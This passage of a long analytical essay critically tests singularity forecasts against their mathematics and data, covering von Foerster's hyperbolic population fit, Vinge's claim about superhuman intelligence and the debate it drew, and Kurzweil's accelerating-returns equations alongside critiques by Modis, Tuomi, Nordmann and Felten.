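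Other mechanisms lead to the same curve, so a good fit does not establish Kremer's. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) derives the curve by assuming that births depend on the number of possible pairs of people, which is about N²/2. This is hard to believe of families, since people in a country of 100 million do not each have ten times as many children as people in a country of 10 million. Von Foerster and colleagues had considered that mates are easier to find in a larger population, but judged that in most species competition more than cancels this advantage.

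### Fitted dates that move

Later authors fitted similar curves to newer or longer records and obtained different singular dates.

| Fit | Population data | Singular date |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | time of Christ to the 1950s | 2026.87 ± 5.50 |
| Johansen and Sornette, power law | year 0 to 1998 | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette, power law with oscillations | year 0 to 1998 | 2056, or 2079 in a second solution |
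| Yakovenko, earlier phase | 10,000 BCE to 1700 | 3130 |
| Yakovenko, later phase | 1700 to 2000 | 2030 |

Johansen and Sornette acknowledged that a plain power law leaves the date of the singularity very uncertain. They added oscillations that speed up as that date approaches, and repeated the fit after removing points from the beginning or end of the record. This gave a date of 2052 ± 10, although the fit to data ending in 1970 was inconsistent with the others. They were encouraged that fits to the Dow Jones share index and world output gave about the same date.

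The physicist Yakovenko tested for hyperbolic growth by plotting the reciprocal of population, 1/N, against time. From about 1800 to 2000 the points lie close to a straight line that would reach zero in 2030. This supports the 1960 result, but only for the last few centuries. Before 1700 population followed a slower curve with a singular date of 3130. If that trend had continued, only about 0.8 billion people would be alive today. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the start of the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels. The change made the singular date 1,100 years earlier.

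The fitted date thus depends heavily on when the forecaster lives, and Bellina and colleagues conclude that a reliable estimate is almost impossible. They illustrate this with an example from the 1960 article, in which von Foerster and colleagues wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These are margins of error around 2027, and von Foerster and colleagues offered them as a reason for confidence, since their own margin was only about ten years. Bellina and colleagues instead say that Charlemagne, with data up to the year 800, would have predicted a singularity 300 years ahead of his own time, and Napoleon one only 30 years ahead.

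The original version of the example is less reassuring than it sounds. Charlemagne lived about 1,200 years before the predicted date, so his margin was about a quarter of the time remaining. Elizabeth's was also about a quarter, and Napoleon's and the 1960 paper's were about a seventh. The margins shrink mainly because the date gets closer. They also assume that the same hyperbola holds throughout, which a forecaster cannot know. In Nautilus, Birchenall gives the example of an observer in 200 BCE who extends the trends of the Neolithic, the age of the first farmers, and expects today's population by the year 1000.

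Bellina and colleagues also object that a singularity may come from treating time as continuous. If population changes in steps, it is finite after every step. The 7% hyperbola, dA/dt = 0.07A², becomes infinite after 14.3 years. If A instead changes once a year, by 0.07A², it is only about 10 in year 15, but reaches about 200,000 in year 20 and 2.9 billion in year 21. The explosive growth still happens, a few years later, so the objection affects the date more than whether to expect very fast growth.

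### The slowdown as a blurred singularity

By the time Johansen and Sornette published, population growth had been slowing for some thirty years. They argued that this was not evidence against their model, because in nature friction and the finite size of real systems always round off a singularity before it becomes infinite. They compared it to a coin spinning on a table, which turns faster and faster as it settles, until air resistance and contact with the table stop it. On this view, the slowdown since 1970 is a sign that humanity has already entered the transition to a new regime. The slowdown began about 80 years before their critical time, a gap of only 4% of the two thousand years they studied.

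The growth trend did have to break before the singular date, and limits on childbearing meant that population had to depart from it decades earlier. But this reading makes the theory very hard to refute, because both acceleration and deceleration count as evidence for it. It also doesn't make the fitted curve a better forecast. With the paper's rounded constants, the plain power law gives roughly 12 billion people for 2026, nearly 50% more than the actual population.

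Yakovenko also tries to describe the slowdown, by replacing T − t in the hyperbola with √((T − t)² + τ²), where τ is a constant of 32 years. The new curve is close to the old one long before T, but it stays finite and reaches a maximum of 8.23 billion in 2030. The formula puts the peak at T whatever the data, so the peak's match with the old singular date is an assumption rather than a finding. The predicted maximum already looks too low if 8.3 billion people are alive, and according to Nautilus, the United Nations expects around 10 billion by 2100.

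Bellina and colleagues argue that the singular date gives no warning of a slowdown. Their model, like the 1960 equation, contains no limiting factors, so they say it cannot predict when such factors will take effect. This seems right about the cause of the slowdown. The 1960 equation implied that growth had to depart from its curve by 2026, but it did not include child mortality, schooling or contraception, which one had to study to see the slowdown coming.

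Unlike an exponential trend, the doomsday equation reaches infinity at a finite date. It had a plausible mechanism and made good predictions for thirty years, but population growth still slowed. Anyone who projects a singularity from hyperbolic growth in technology therefore needs evidence that the feedback driving it is still working, starting with whether the growth rate is still rising.

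## Vinge's singularity as a limit on prediction

Vernor Vinge claimed that people cannot foresee what follows the creation of an intelligence greater than their own. This could be true whatever shape the curve of progress has. The argument from population growth, by contrast, depended on a fitted hyperbola, and the feedback behind that growth weakened once richer families had fewer children. Writers often trace Vinge's idea to von Neumann, but von Neumann's recorded remark is a much weaker claim.

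### Ulam's sentence about von Neumann

The remark survives in one sentence of an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about how the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live seemed to be approaching a singularity beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". He was paraphrasing von Neumann, who had died the year before, and the sentence leaves it unclear which of them chose the word "singularity". It was already in the first draft, which Ulam wrote in haste to meet a deadline, and Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958).

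The sentence is about the end of familiar human life, which is different from some quantity becoming infinite or nobody being able to foresee what comes next. It mentions no machines, date or curve. Just before it, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that people might lose their curiosity about science and turn to entirely different things. The conversation may have been as much about human interests as about inventions.

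On the next page, Ulam writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, this means extending a function beyond the region where it is known, and a singularity can block the extension. Ulam does not connect this phrase to his earlier mention of a singularity. Extrapolation can also fail without a singularity. Ulam reports that von Neumann's forecasts of the Second World War were mostly right, but that von Neumann also thought another calamity was extremely likely soon afterwards, and it never came.

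### What Vinge claimed in 1993

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, thought von Neumann had normal progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it people would merely get more technical riches than they could absorb. He saw four ways such intelligence might arise: engineers might build superhumanly intelligent computers, a large computer network might "wake up" together with its users, the link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

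The first three routes depend on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge therefore expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge's argument uses the hardware trend only to estimate the date when computing power, which remains finite, crosses a level that someone has chosen as significant. The right level was very uncertain. Vinge reports that at a workshop in August 1992, one minority of participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while another thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, closing the first gap takes about 20 years and closing the second about 66. Vinge added that if the larger figure was right, the singularity might never come, because hardware performance would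 level off once engineers could not automate hardware design.

Vinge argued by analogy that faster minds would bring a break with the past. Natural selection works by trial and error in the real world, but humans can test plans in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. In his view, minds that ran such simulations even faster would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals, and they would build even more intelligent successors in less time (Good's intelligence explosion). Vinge called this a singularity because people would then have to discard their old models of the world.

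Vinge's singularity doesn't require a curve that reaches infinity. If machine intelligence rose to ten times the human level, on some agreed measure, and stayed there, the curve would be finite at every date, yet our old models for predicting the future might still be useless. A steep curve isn't sufficient either. In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge agreed that nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules, would not bring a singularity without superhuman intelligence, because the design problems would grow until progress levelled off. He also wrote that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" is its suggestion that something becomes infinite, which he had never meant. He had borrowed the word from general relativity to describe a place where a smooth, simple model fails and one needs a more complicated description.

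### Benford's resistive term

Those replies come from an exchange organised by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did so, and Vinge answered them. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) then debated the idea for two weeks in September on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical future technology.

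The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford objected that a simple resistive term makes any singularity finite, and that some resistance is always present. He meant that nothing works perfectly, so equipment breaks down and power fails.

Mathematically, this is true only of resistance that eventually outweighs the feedback. Subtracting a drag of 0.01A from the 7% hyperbola, dA/dt = 0.07A², only delays the infinity from 14.3 years to 15.4, because the drag grows more slowly than the feedback. A drag of 0.00007A³ removes the infinity, because it cancels the feedback at A = 1,000 and growth stops there. But A still passes 500 after 14.4 years, so resistance can remove the infinity and still leave most of the rise in place.

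Vinge agreed that nothing in his version becomes infinite. He wondered how the resistance would appear, and suggested that some seemingly immovable barriers might be misconceptions. Benford's objection rules out a finite-time singularity if the resistance is strong enough, but it does not address whether humans could understand a superior mind.

### From "smarter than us" to "unpredictable by us"

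Vinge argues that minds more intelligent than people will determine the course of events, and that people cannot anticipate what such minds will decide. He concludes that people cannot anticipate the course of events.

A good argument supports a limited version of the first part. Anyone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player could play equally well, so a weaker player must be unable to predict them all. But the weaker player can predict with some confidence that she will lose, and that her opponent's bishops will move diagonally. Greater intelligence makes individual steps harder to predict, but it can make the result easier to predict if we know the intelligence's goal and the rules it must follow.

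Finney, a programmer, examined the popular comparison in which posthumans are to us as we are to insects. Insects probably understand nothing, so he asked whether their built-in model of the world works on humans. It works fairly well at the level of detail that matters to an insect. Butterflies flee from large animals, including humans, and lice and cockroaches have long thrived around people. By the same analogy, people might predict some simple things about posthumans without following their thoughts. They could still miss serious dangers, just as cockroaches cannot anticipate a new insecticide.

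Hanson doubted that every mind is incomprehensible to less intelligent ones. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans have general language and logic, so someone could explain even a very strange mind to us, at least in outline. Groups of people already manage systems that no single member understands. Hanson expected the future to become gradually harder to predict the further ahead we look, as it always has, rather than become impossible to predict past some point.

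The physicist Michael Nielsen added that forecasters can make useful predictions without being certain, as long as they can judge some outcomes more likely than others. Physics and computer science already rule out some outcomes for any mind, however intelligent. Relativity gives strong reason to think that no signal can travel faster than light, and computer scientists have proved that certain problems have no efficient method of solution. These limits are little help in predicting politics or daily life after superhuman intelligence arrives, which Nielsen acknowledged might be impossible to forecast.

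The second part of the inference is also open to doubt. The philosopher Max More argued that a superhuman mind would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and organisations, which would keep its effects to a pace others could follow. Benford likewise expected those who raced ahead to depend on everyone else for physical necessities. Vinge thought they would soon have their own infrastructure. Neither side offered evidence about how long that would take.

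Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He distinguished the mild claim that progress in a superhuman world would be less knowable than past progress from the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He still leaned towards the strong claim by intuition, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible. He suggested that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, but draw on far better unconscious processing, much as people draw on intuition.

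The strong claim also implies, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out, that nobody has any reason to act now to make the world after the singularity a good one, because nobody can know anything about it. Vinge did not accept that conclusion. He wrote that if the transition is slow, thinking about what superhumans might be like is "a matter of life and death".

### What remained in dispute

In *Singularity*, on the email list, Hanson (1998) accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants may become very hard to imagine over a billion years, and that Vinge's radical claim was that this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson took the supporting argument to be that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over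 a hundred thousand years in which human brains ran no faster. He added that computers had become vastly faster over the previous century without much increase in the rate of progress.

Finney replied that there might still have been too little computing power to matter. This was a fair answer in 1998, but it leaves open how much would be enough.

Vinge then restated his position as two points: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson gave up and concluded that Vinge meant only that big changes will come when we get superhumans. This is slightly unfair, because the second point is about how understandable the changes would be, not just how big. But understandability is a matter of degree, and Vinge offered no way to measure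 it. Comparing the accuracy of ten-year forecasts made before and after superhuman intelligence appeared would show whether they had got worse, but this could not be done in advance.

Vinge was less certain that a singularity would come than his 1993 essay suggests. When he ranked the possibilities on the list, the second most likely was that it never happens, because programmers fail to manage the complexity of large systems. He had sketched a reason in his replies under the name "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". The best achievable software might improve only with the logarithm of hardware power, in which case exponential hardware growth would improve software by the same fixed amount each year. Vinge did not claim that this was true, but it is a clear case of exponential progress that leads to no singularity, even in his sense of the word.

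### The event horizon

Discussions of unpredictability often use black holes as an analogy, but they tend to confuse the singularity, which lies at the centre, with the event horizon, the boundary from within which no information can escape. In The Technium, Kevin Kelly describes an object falling past this boundary, after which nobody can know anything about its future, but he calls the boundary the singularity.

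A black hole's centre and its horizon would make different metaphors, because the model itself breaks down at the centre, while the horizon only blocks the view from outside. Vinge is partly responsible for the confusion, since his remark about discarding old models fits the centre, but the "opaque wall" that he said science fiction writers had begun to see across the future fits the horizon better.

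The event horizon of a black hole is a poor metaphor even for a limit on prediction. General relativity predicts what happens to someone who has crossed the horizon, including how long she has left, although nobody outside can ever check. In contrast, people who live long enough will see the technological future that Vinge claims they can't predict. His singularity is better called a prediction horizon, a time beyond which present models are said to give no usable forecast.

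### Whether a prediction horizon has a date

Michael Lorrey argued on the list that the singularity recedes like an ordinary horizon, so nobody will ever reach it. In his view, people become more intelligent as they approach it and can therefore see further. He added that internet culture was already incomprehensible to some people in 1998. Kelly similarly calls the singularity a "traveling mirage" and thinks that people inside a great transition cannot perceive it. He imagines a caveman telling his friends that they have begun to use words, and the friends not understanding what he means.

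Another participant, den Otter, answered Lorrey that if the singularity means the emergence of superintelligence, it is a real event with a fixed date. This is compatible with Lorrey's position, which concerns how far ahead anyone can forecast. That distance depends on who is forecasting and when, but the first superhuman machine would still appear on a particular day, at least if people had agreed on a test for "superhuman". Vinge conceded that a person who became superhuman might see only a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" because the change could be so large that it is doubtful whether the result would still be the same person, and he compared it to the growth of an embryo into a child. Lorrey's argument gives no reason to think that the horizon recedes for people who do not become superhuman.

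Whether a trend alone can imply a fixed date beyond which prediction fails depends on the growth curve. Suppose forecasters can predict only as far ahead as the point when technology has doubled from its present level. The table shows how far ahead that is on the two curves that start at 7% growth.

| Forecast made in year | Horizon if growth is exponential | Horizon if growth is hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
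| 0 | year 9.9 | year 7.1 |
| 5 | year 14.9 | year 9.6 |
| 10 | year 19.9 | year 12.1 |
| 14 | year 23.9 | year 14.1 |

Under exponential growth the horizon always stays 9.9 years ahead, but under hyperbolic growth it approaches the singular date, year 14.29, so forecasters can predict less and less far ahead as that date nears.

The result for the exponential depends partly on the assumption about forecasters. If they can cope only with a fixed amount of change, equal to all the technology that existed in year 0, their forecasting range shrinks on the exponential too, from 9.9 years at the start to less than five days by year 100. The range never reaches zero, so there is still no date at which prediction stops, but long-range forecasting would have become impossible in practice long before year 100.

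## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil bases his argument for a singularity on the hardware trend itself, which Vinge used only to guess when superhuman machines might appear. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" holds that technology grows at least exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next, and he concludes that a Singularity will come in 2045. Although this is the best-known argument that exponential growth leads to a singularity, the equations he accepts never reach infinity, and he rejected others he derived that do.

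### From knowledge to a double exponential

The mathematics is in the appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). V is the power of computers, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build them. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power, dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give

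dW/dt = c₁c₂W

so W grows exponentially. He considers the first assumption cautious, because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. If a better circuit and a better algorithm each double a computer's speed, the computer becomes four times as fast.

His data on twentieth-century machines showed faster growth than this. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the century, every two years in the middle and every year by the time he wrote. To explain why the doubling time shrank, he adds the resources spent on computing, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially too, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). If knowledge grows in proportion to both computing power and resources, then

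dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The growth rate of W now rises exponentially with time, which makes W a double exponential.

In this equation, resources (N) depend only on the date, not on knowledge (W). Yet the appendix also attributes economic growth to the growing power of technology. If resources respond to knowledge even weakly, as N = cW^b with b slightly above zero, then dW/dt is proportional to W^(1+b) and growth is hyperbolic. Kurzweil's double exponential stays finite because he leaves this feedback out.

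### The equations Kurzweil rejects

The appendix goes on to several equations with a finite-time singularity. In one, dW/dt = C^W, where C is a constant above 1. If W starts at zero, it becomes infinite at t = 1/ln C. For C = 2 that is t = 1.44, although W has only reached about 5 at t = 1.40. Kurzweil also notes that dW/dt = W² has a singularity, as does any power of W above one. (He had discussed equations of this kind with the roboticist Hans Moravec.)

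He rejects them because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the trends so far match a double exponential. His preferred equation is

dW/dt = W + W ln W

The extra term, W ln W, represents a network effect. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed that the value of a network with n users is proportional to n². Kurzweil thinks this is too high, because the Internet would not become twice as valuable to him if it doubled in size. He takes the value to each user as proportional to log n, so the value of the whole network is proportional to n log n. With Metcalfe's rule, the extra term would be W², and W would become infinite at a finite date. Whether the model has a singularity therefore depends on the choice of rule, and the appendix doesn't explain why knowledge should follow either one.

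Ord's test confirms that the preferred equation has no finite-time singularity. The time needed to climb from 1 to a higher level M is

∫ dW/(W + W ln W), from 1 to M, = ln(1 + ln M)

This has no upper limit as M grows. The exact solution from a start at 1 is W = exp(e^t − 1). (The appendix prints exp(e^t), which solves dW/dt = W ln W instead. Both are finite at every date.)

The table compares the two earlier curves with this equation, slowed down so that it also starts at 1 and initially grows 7% a year.

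| Level | Exponential | Kurzweil's equation | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.7 years | 29.5 years | 14.27 years |
| 1 million | 197 years | 38.5 years | 14.29 years |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 3,289 years | 77.8 years | 14.29 years |

Hut's objection about division by zero doesn't apply to Kurzweil's double exponential, just as it doesn't apply to the exponential. But Kurzweil's argument from finite matter and energy counts against his own equation as well as the hyperbola. His curve grows by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ in 78 years, which no finite stock of matter could support. Finite resources imply a ceiling, and none of the three curves has one, so his case for the double exponential rests on its fit to past data.

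### A Singularity with finite growth rates

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) describes the Singularity as change so fast and deep that it is "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He adds that mathematically there is no rupture, and that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". He expects progress to look infinitely fast only to people with unaided brains, and thinks people will keep up by merging with their machines. Unlike Vinge (1993), he thinks we can already say meaningful things about life after the Singularity.

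Kurzweil also estimates in the essay that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He concludes that people will see 100 years of progress, measured at the 2001 rate, within 25 years, and about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century. These figures follow only if each decade is counted at the rate it reaches at its end. If the rate rises smoothly, 25 years still bring about 67 years of progress, and the century about 14,800.

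It is less clear what a "year of progress" is. Kurzweil measures the rate of progress by how often paradigm shifts occur, and his 2005 book supports the trend with lists of milestones from the Big Bang to the Internet. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis complains that these lists came from his own articles and were weaker evidence than the book suggests. Of the fourteen lists he had collected, one consisted of his own guesses and another had arrived without dates, which he supplied himself. Some of the data came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. According to Modis, Kurzweil then added a fifteenth list, the average of thirteen of the others, and claimed fifteen independent sources.

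### How 2045 follows from a chosen level

Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, repeats his predictions of human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claim that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines.

The numbers in the 2005 appendix roughly explain Kurzweil's date of 2045. He estimates that matching the functions of a human brain takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so matching ten billion brains takes 10²⁶. He fits a double exponential to the computing power that $1,000 buys, and on this curve $1,000 buys the equivalent of one brain in about 2023 and of the whole human race in about 2049. He also estimates that about a trillion dollars a year, a billion times $1,000, is available for computation. By 2049, then, one year's spending would buy a billion times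 the computing power of all human brains. That is four years later than his date, but larger budgets would close the gap.

The curve crosses Kurzweil's threshold for the Singularity in 2045, but nothing special happens to it then. Its doubling time shrinks from about 14 months in 2005 to about 8 months in 2045, and does not fall to one month until about 2218. If the threshold were instead a trillion dollars buying the computing power of just one human race, the same curve would put the Singularity in 2026.

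The threshold could also be higher. Kurzweil estimates that a simulation reproducing the important details of every neuron and connection in the brain would need 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times his first estimate. The next table shows when $1,000 buys various levels of computing power. The last three columns start from the curve's value for 2005, about 5 × 10¹⁰ calculations per second, and hold the doubling time constant.

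| Calculations per second for $1,000 | Kurzweil's curve | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ (one brain) | 2023 | 2023 | 2040 | 2058 |
| 10²⁶ (all human brains) | 2049 | 2056 | 2107 | 2158 |
| 10²⁹ (a thousand times more) | 2055 | 2066 | 2127 | 2188 |

Raising the level a thousandfold delays the date by only 6 years on Kurzweil's curve, and by 10, 20 or 30 years if the doubling time stays at one, two or three years. This is a strength of his method, since even a very large error about the brain changes the date little while growth is fast. The doubling time matters much more. Increasing it from one year to three delays the date for 10²⁶ by a century.

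### Why an exponential has no knee

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil says we are near the "knee" of the exponential, where growth becomes explosive. Modis objects that the knee's position depends on how the chart is drawn, much as Kelly objected about the near-vertical part of the curve. Modis plots the same exponential with four different vertical scales, and the apparent knee moves from time 70 to time 7.

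The 7% exponential shows why. It grows tenfold every 33 years, so moving 33 years along the curve has the same effect as adding a zero to every number on the vertical axis. On a square chart covering 100 years, the knee can be defined as the point where the line climbs at 45 degrees, which is always a seventh of the way up the chart. The knee is in year 5 if the vertical axis ends at 10, year 38 if it ends at 100, and year 71 if it ends at 1,000.

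A logistic curve has a natural landmark halfway to its ceiling, where growth stops speeding up. Modis says the knee of an exponential can only be a level that most observers would call high. Kurzweil came close to accepting this in his reply to Kelly.

### Logistic curves and the chain of paradigms

Modis's main objection is that all natural growth is logistic. He says Kurzweil mocks people who extend straight lines on ordinary graph paper and then does the same on logarithmic paper. In his view, the double exponential is an artefact of dividing one logistic curve, the performance of processors, by another, their falling price. The quotient need not be a double exponential and can grow more slowly than an exponential.

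Modis then tries to estimate how much growth remains. He argues that world population reached its knee in about 1950, at 28% of an eventual ceiling of 9 billion. American oil production reached its knee at about 10% of its ceiling, and the number of transistors on a chip at about 3%. From these cases he infers that no quantity grows more than a hundredfold after its knee. For supercomputers, he treats 2045 as the knee. Kurzweil's trend reaches 6 × 10²³ operations per second in that year, so Modis puts the final ceiling below 10²⁵, whereas Kurzweil forecasts 10⁵⁰ and beyond.

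This calculation depends on the knee, which Modis says nobody can define. Kurzweil had put the knee at about the time of writing, and Modis uses that date in a separate calculation about milestones. The fastest supercomputer of 2005 performed about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so under the hundredfold rule a knee in 2005 would imply a ceiling of at most 3 × 10¹⁶. Supercomputers passed that level within ten years and reached 10¹⁸ in 2022. The rule therefore fails with Kurzweil's date for the knee, and there is no independent way to find a better one.

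Kurzweil answers the general objection by saying that he already allows for S-curves. On his account, a method of computing, which he calls a paradigm, grows exponentially until it exhausts its potential, and then another takes over. The 2001 essay lists five paradigms: the mechanical calculators used for the 1890 census, machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits. Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 without stopping the larger trend. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) names three-dimensional molecular computing as the sixth. Modis acknowledges that the book also accepts an eventual limit to the whole sequence, but only in the very distant future.

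A chain of S-curves can produce exponential growth. If each paradigm lasts 20 years and its ceiling is a thousand times the previous one, computing power doubles about every two years for as long as the chain continues. But if the ceiling rises by a factor of 1,000, then 100, then 10, growth slows with every new paradigm. We cannot tell from the idea of a chain how large the next factor will be, or whether there will be another paradigm. Kurzweil infers both from five past paradigms. Those cases are some evidence against Modis's claim that growth must level off soon, but not enough to support a forecast as far ahead as 2045.

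### Tuomi's chip data and the price of computing

Modis disputes how long the trend will last, while Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, disputes that it was ever regular. Tuomi plotted the number of transistors on every Intel microprocessor from 1971 until the late 1990s. In the first decade the number doubled about every 22 months. After Intel introduced the 80386 family, the doubling time was closer to 33 months, and within the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families it was about 54 months. If the number had doubled every 18 months, as is popularly assumed, from the 2,250 transistors on the first chip, it would have been about 1.4 billion higher in 2000 than the Pentium 4's actual count.

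A two-year doubling time fits much better, overestimating the Pentium 4's 42 million transistors by only about 10 million. Tuomi's data therefore count against a smooth curve and the 18-month version of the law, but they are compatible with roughly exponential growth over three decades. Part of the late rise occurred because Intel had begun to put memory, which packs transistors more densely, on the same chip as the processor.

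The economist Arnold Kling points out that the data tend to show a doubling time closer to three years than to 18 months, and that the difference greatly affects long-range predictions such as Kurzweil's. The table of dates above supports his point.

Kurzweil published a response to Tuomi in 2003, but he had already argued in his 2001 essay that transistor counts are the wrong measure. He prefers computing speed per unit of cost, which also captures improvements in the design of processors and memory. This answers the objection about transistors, but speed is hard to measure consistently. Tuomi notes that the processor in the original IBM PC took about twelve clock cycles to carry out one instruction, while later processors carried out three or more per cycle, and a single instruction could also handle more data. Chips are also hard to date, and the choice of dates can easily make a trend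 look smoother than it was. For example, a common type of memory chip could be dated to 1976, when it became available, or to about 1983, when manufacturers shipped it in the largest numbers.

In the early 2020s, computing power per dollar was about three to seven years behind Kurzweil's curve, depending on the type of arithmetic counted. The curve predicted 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 by about 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, launched in late 2022 at $1,599, performs about 83 trillion ordinary 32-bit calculations per second, according to the company's specifications. That is 5 × 10¹³ for $1,000, less than 1% of the predicted level, and the curve had reached it in 2016. The card is much faster at the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that suits AI programs. Nvidia's highest figure for 8-bit arithmetic works out at 8 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, which the curve reached in about 2020.

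The next card in the series, the RTX 5090, came out in January 2025 at $1,999. It performs about 105 trillion 32-bit calculations per second, or again about 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000. At launch prices, this kind of computing became no cheaper in more than two years, while on Kurzweil's curve computing power per dollar doubles in less than one. Two cards from one company are too few to establish a general slowdown, but they don't show the doubling time shrinking.

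### Nordmann on extrapolation

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) doubts that technological progress has accelerated at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer, and child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80% in her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, thinks he has seen less change than she did. Computing has grown exponentially in his lifetime, but he sees no such acceleration in the treatment of cancer or stroke.

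Even if progress had accelerated, Nordmann argues, extending the line would still be naive. He gives the example of the brain-machine interface, a device that lets people send signals to a computer by thought. People could send 2 bits per minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts concluded that such devices would match the speed of speech by 2020. An exponential through those two figures actually gives 1.4 million bits per minute in 2020, or about 3,000 letters a second. Nordmann objects that the enthusiasts ignored the great concentration a person needs to send each bit, which limits the speed. To remove that limit, scientists would have to know far more about how thoughts correspond to processes in the brain, and faster electronics alone would not provide that knowledge.

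Several readers of the article disagreed. One, signing as TomC, wrote that he had shared Nordmann's impression until he tried to list the inventions that had affected people's lives since about 1957. His list had dozens of items, including pacemakers, container shipping and mobile phones. He also argued that past acceleration is only supporting evidence for a singularity, because what matters is whether someone can build a machine that improves itself. A list of inventions can't settle whether progress has accelerated unless people agree on how to weigh antibiotics against the Internet. But Nordmann's point about bottlenecks doesn't depend on such a list. Kurzweil writes in his appendix that his formulas apply especially to information technology, so anyone who extends them to medicine has to show that a lack of computing power is what holds medicine back.

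### Felten on steady gains from exponential computing

Felten accepts that computing power has grown exponentially, by about 60% a year, and asks what people have gained from it. In his second post for Princeton CITP, he uses computer chess as a test. Elo ratings measure playing skill, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64% against her. Between the 1980s and the 2010s, computer hardware and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, but the ratings of the best programs rose almost linearly.

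If designing better machines has similarly diminishing returns, Kurzweil's second assumption fails. He takes knowledge to grow in proportion to computing power, whereas Felten considers the case where it grows in proportion to the logarithm of computing power. Machine intelligence would then grow only slightly faster than a straight line. For example, if W again starts at 1 but follows dW/dt = 0.07(1 + ln W), it also grows at 7% a year initially, but takes about 2,100 years to reach 1,000, compared with 99 years for the exponential. Felten admits nobody knows whether machine design resembles chess in this respect, but he finds it very plausible and thinks those who predict an intelligence explosion have to show otherwise.

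Some readers objected that a steady rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. Felten replied in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that changing the scale can turn any straight line into an exponential, and vice versa. Chess ratings rose by about 50 points a year, which means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent, ignoring draws, grew exponentially, doubling about every 2.4 years. Felten considers Elo the natural scale because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes of equal width in Elo points. Another reader, Sami Liedes, answered that we can only rank players from weaker to stronger, so every numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this is arguably true of chess, but thought that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of images that a program misidentifies.

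If Liedes is right, we can't tell from chess whether exponential growth in computing yields linear or exponential gains in ability. Changing the scale also doesn't remove a ceiling on ability. Felten cites research that puts perfect play at a rating of about 3,600, only 100 to 200 points above the best programs of the time, so he expected progress to level off within a few years.

Kurzweil's 2001 essay suggests a different reply, that people notice exponential growth only once the numbers are large. The public hardly noticed when the Internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s, but did notice a decade later when it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same time. Chess programs overtook the best human players while improving by a steady 50 rating points a year, so crossing an important threshold does not require exponential growth in ability. Any curve that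 keeps rising will cross the threshold, provided that its ceiling is higher.

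## Solomonoff's and Moravec's models of machines that speed up their own design

An exponential trend in computing can turn into a curve with a finite-time singularity if computers take over the research that keeps the trend going. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff put this idea into equations in 1985, and Hans Moravec did the same in 1999 and 2003. Ord's 2026 paper shows that the singularities in their models depend on how long each round of improvement takes.

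### Good's explosion has no curve

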